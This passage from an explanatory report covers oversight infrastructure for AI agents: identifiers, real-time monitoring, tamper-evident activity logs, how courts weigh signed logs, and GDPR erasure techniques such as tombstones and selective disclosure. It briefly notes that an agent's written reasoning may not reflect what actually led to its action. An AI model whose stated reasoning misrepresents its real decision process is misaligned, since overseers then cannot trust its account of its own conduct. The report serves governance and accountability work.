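The AI Act mostly requires companies to log their own systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, focuses instead on what outsiders need to know about an agent. It proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The company that deploys an agent could implement most of these measures. If people run agents themselves, cloud companies and the services the agents use could supply some of the information. Chan and colleagues also warn that the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power.

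*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, with attached information such as safety test results. Its argument is partly commercial. A bank that can't tell who is behind an agent may refuse to deal with it, which would give operators a reason to adopt identifiers before any law requires them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds systems for reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions. Tracing a mistaken order for 100 seats is of limited use if nobody can cancel it. With an identifier, the airline knows whom to contact, but it would still need linked records of the agent's path to find out where the number 100 came from.

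In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. In a concept paper published the same month, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their "actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie an action to the person who authorised it. Logging intent is harder than logging actions, because an agent's written reasoning may not be what led to its action.

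The planned NIST project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from. The protocols and standards NIST was considering deal with identity, permissions and connections to tools, and none is a format for tamper-evident logs. The project is meant to produce a voluntary practice guide for companies, based on commercial products.

### Signed logs as evidence

In the EU, a regulation called eIDAS determines what courts presume about electronic signatures and similar tools. A court can't reject one as evidence merely because it is electronic. The strongest presumptions apply only to "qualified" versions, which depend on audited providers on an official list:

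| Qualified tool | What EU law presumes |
|---|---|
| signature, for a person | it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature |
| seal, for a company or other legal entity | the data came from that entity and nobody has altered them |
| time-stamp | the date and time are accurate and nobody has altered the data |
| electronic ledger | the records are in the right order and nobody has altered them |

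Under these presumptions, if host B puts a qualified seal and time-stamp on an arrival record and later disowns the record, B has to produce evidence against it. With an ordinary signature, the person relying on the record may have to prove that the key belonged to B and when B signed.

An agent can't have a qualified signature or seal of its own because it is neither a person nor a company, but its operator could seal the records. Most current agent records, including Passage markers that only the agent signs, would not qualify. A transparency log may well count as an electronic ledger, but the presumption that its entries are in the correct order applies only if qualified providers run it. A court can still accept other records, perhaps with an expert to explain the hash chain.

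No presumption covers whether a log is complete or whether its contents are true. Even a complete and true log may not settle who has to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. The customer had a screenshot, so a signed transcript would have made no difference to the dispute, which was about responsibility. Air Canada claimed that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote, but the Canadian tribunal found the airline negligent.

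A signed log can show that an agent ordered 100 airline seats. A court would still have to decide, under contract and negligence law, whether the order bound the operator, whether the airline should have noticed an obvious mistake, and whether somebody's carelessness caused the loss. The log may help with parts of this, for instance by showing which spending limit was in force.

Failing to produce a log can be more damaging than producing a bad one. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives developers a reason to keep logs even when the AI Act doesn't apply. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial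 losses such as the price of an unwanted ticket.

### Privacy, erasure and anonymity

A full record of an agent's path can reveal what a person is trying to do even if it contains no messages, as it could for Flanagan's job-seeking traveller. The longer a company keeps such records, the more chances hackers have to steal them and others have to demand them for unrelated purposes.

Permanent logs also conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have personal data erased. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. An employer could therefore refuse to erase a hiring agent's log for as long as the AI Act requires it to be kept, but would need another reason after that. Nobody can erase data from a public append-only log, even when the law requires it. In draft guidelines on blockchains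 from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board warned that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR.

Small developers may find identity requirements harder to meet than logging. Sharif estimates that an agent that writes 10,000 records a day would fill only 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Getting certificates that other companies accept could take far more money and paperwork than storing the logs, and large companies could shut out competitors by deciding which certificates count. The EU's 2026 amendment simplifies some documentation for smaller companies but does not exempt them from Article 12.

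Identity checks would also affect people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone whose agent is looking for a domestic violence shelter. A service could let everyone read and ask for identification only before a payment or another action that could harm others. Another compromise would be to give agents identifiers that work like licence plates, which anyone can read but only some authorities can trace to an owner. Somebody would still have to maintain the register of owners and protect it from theft and misuse.

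### Hiding or erasing what a log contains

The simplest technical remedy is to store only hashes in the log and keep the data elsewhere. Hashing alone is weak protection, since a laptop can test all 3.65 million combinations of 10,000 hotels and 365 dates in seconds. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents such guessing, as it did for the airlines' prices in the 1990s protocols. To erase the data later, the operator deletes the original and the random number. A snooper then can't recover the booking from the hash left in the log, but nobody can use the hash as evidence of what the agent booked.

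The entry time and the service's identity may remain visible, and they can be enough to identify someone. Whether a hash is legally personal data depends partly on who holds it. In European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the person. An independent log keeper might benefit from that ruling, but an operator with the original data would not.

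The Agent Audit Trail replaces an erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's ID, timestamp and position in the chain. The tombstone also stores the old record's hash, so that a checker can accept the mismatch with the next record. But an operator could hide misconduct by replacing a record with a tombstone and citing the GDPR. An auditor would see that a record was missing but not whether anyone had asked for its erasure. The tombstone keeps the old signature, but that signature covered the erased content and can't authenticate its replacement. An independent party should therefore sign each tombstone after checking the erasure request.

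A tombstone may also keep a fingerprint of the full original content, made without a random number. Guessing a long conversation from the fingerprint is impractical, but anyone who has a copy can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the copy is genuine.

Another method is to encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy the key when that person asks for erasure. The encrypted record stays in the log, so the hashes still match. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup and nobody has saved the decrypted text. The encryption must also withstand future attacks, since anyone can copy a public log and try to decrypt it later. If the log keeper used elliptic curves to protect the keys, a future quantum computer could recover those keys from the public data, even after everyone had destroyed their copies.

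Selective disclosure lets an agent prove part of a record without showing the rest. Suppose host B creates an arrival record with separate fields for the operator, the previous host, the time and the agent's standing. B hashes each field with a different random number and signs the list of hashes. When the agent reaches host C, it shows the signed list and reveals only the operator and the standing, with their random numbers. C recomputes those two hashes and finds them in the list, but can't read the time or the previous host. The IETF's SD-JWT format works roughly this way.

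C still learns that the agent has been at B, because B's signature is on the list. If the agent shows the same list to D, C and D can compare signatures and link the two visits. To prevent this, B could issue a batch of differently randomised lists or use a newer type of signature that lets the agent make a fresh proof each time. Neither method stops C and D from recognising the agent by its network address or payment details. An agent can also use selective disclosure to hide an expulsion, so C should insist on seeing certain fields and treat a refusal as a reason to turn the agent away.
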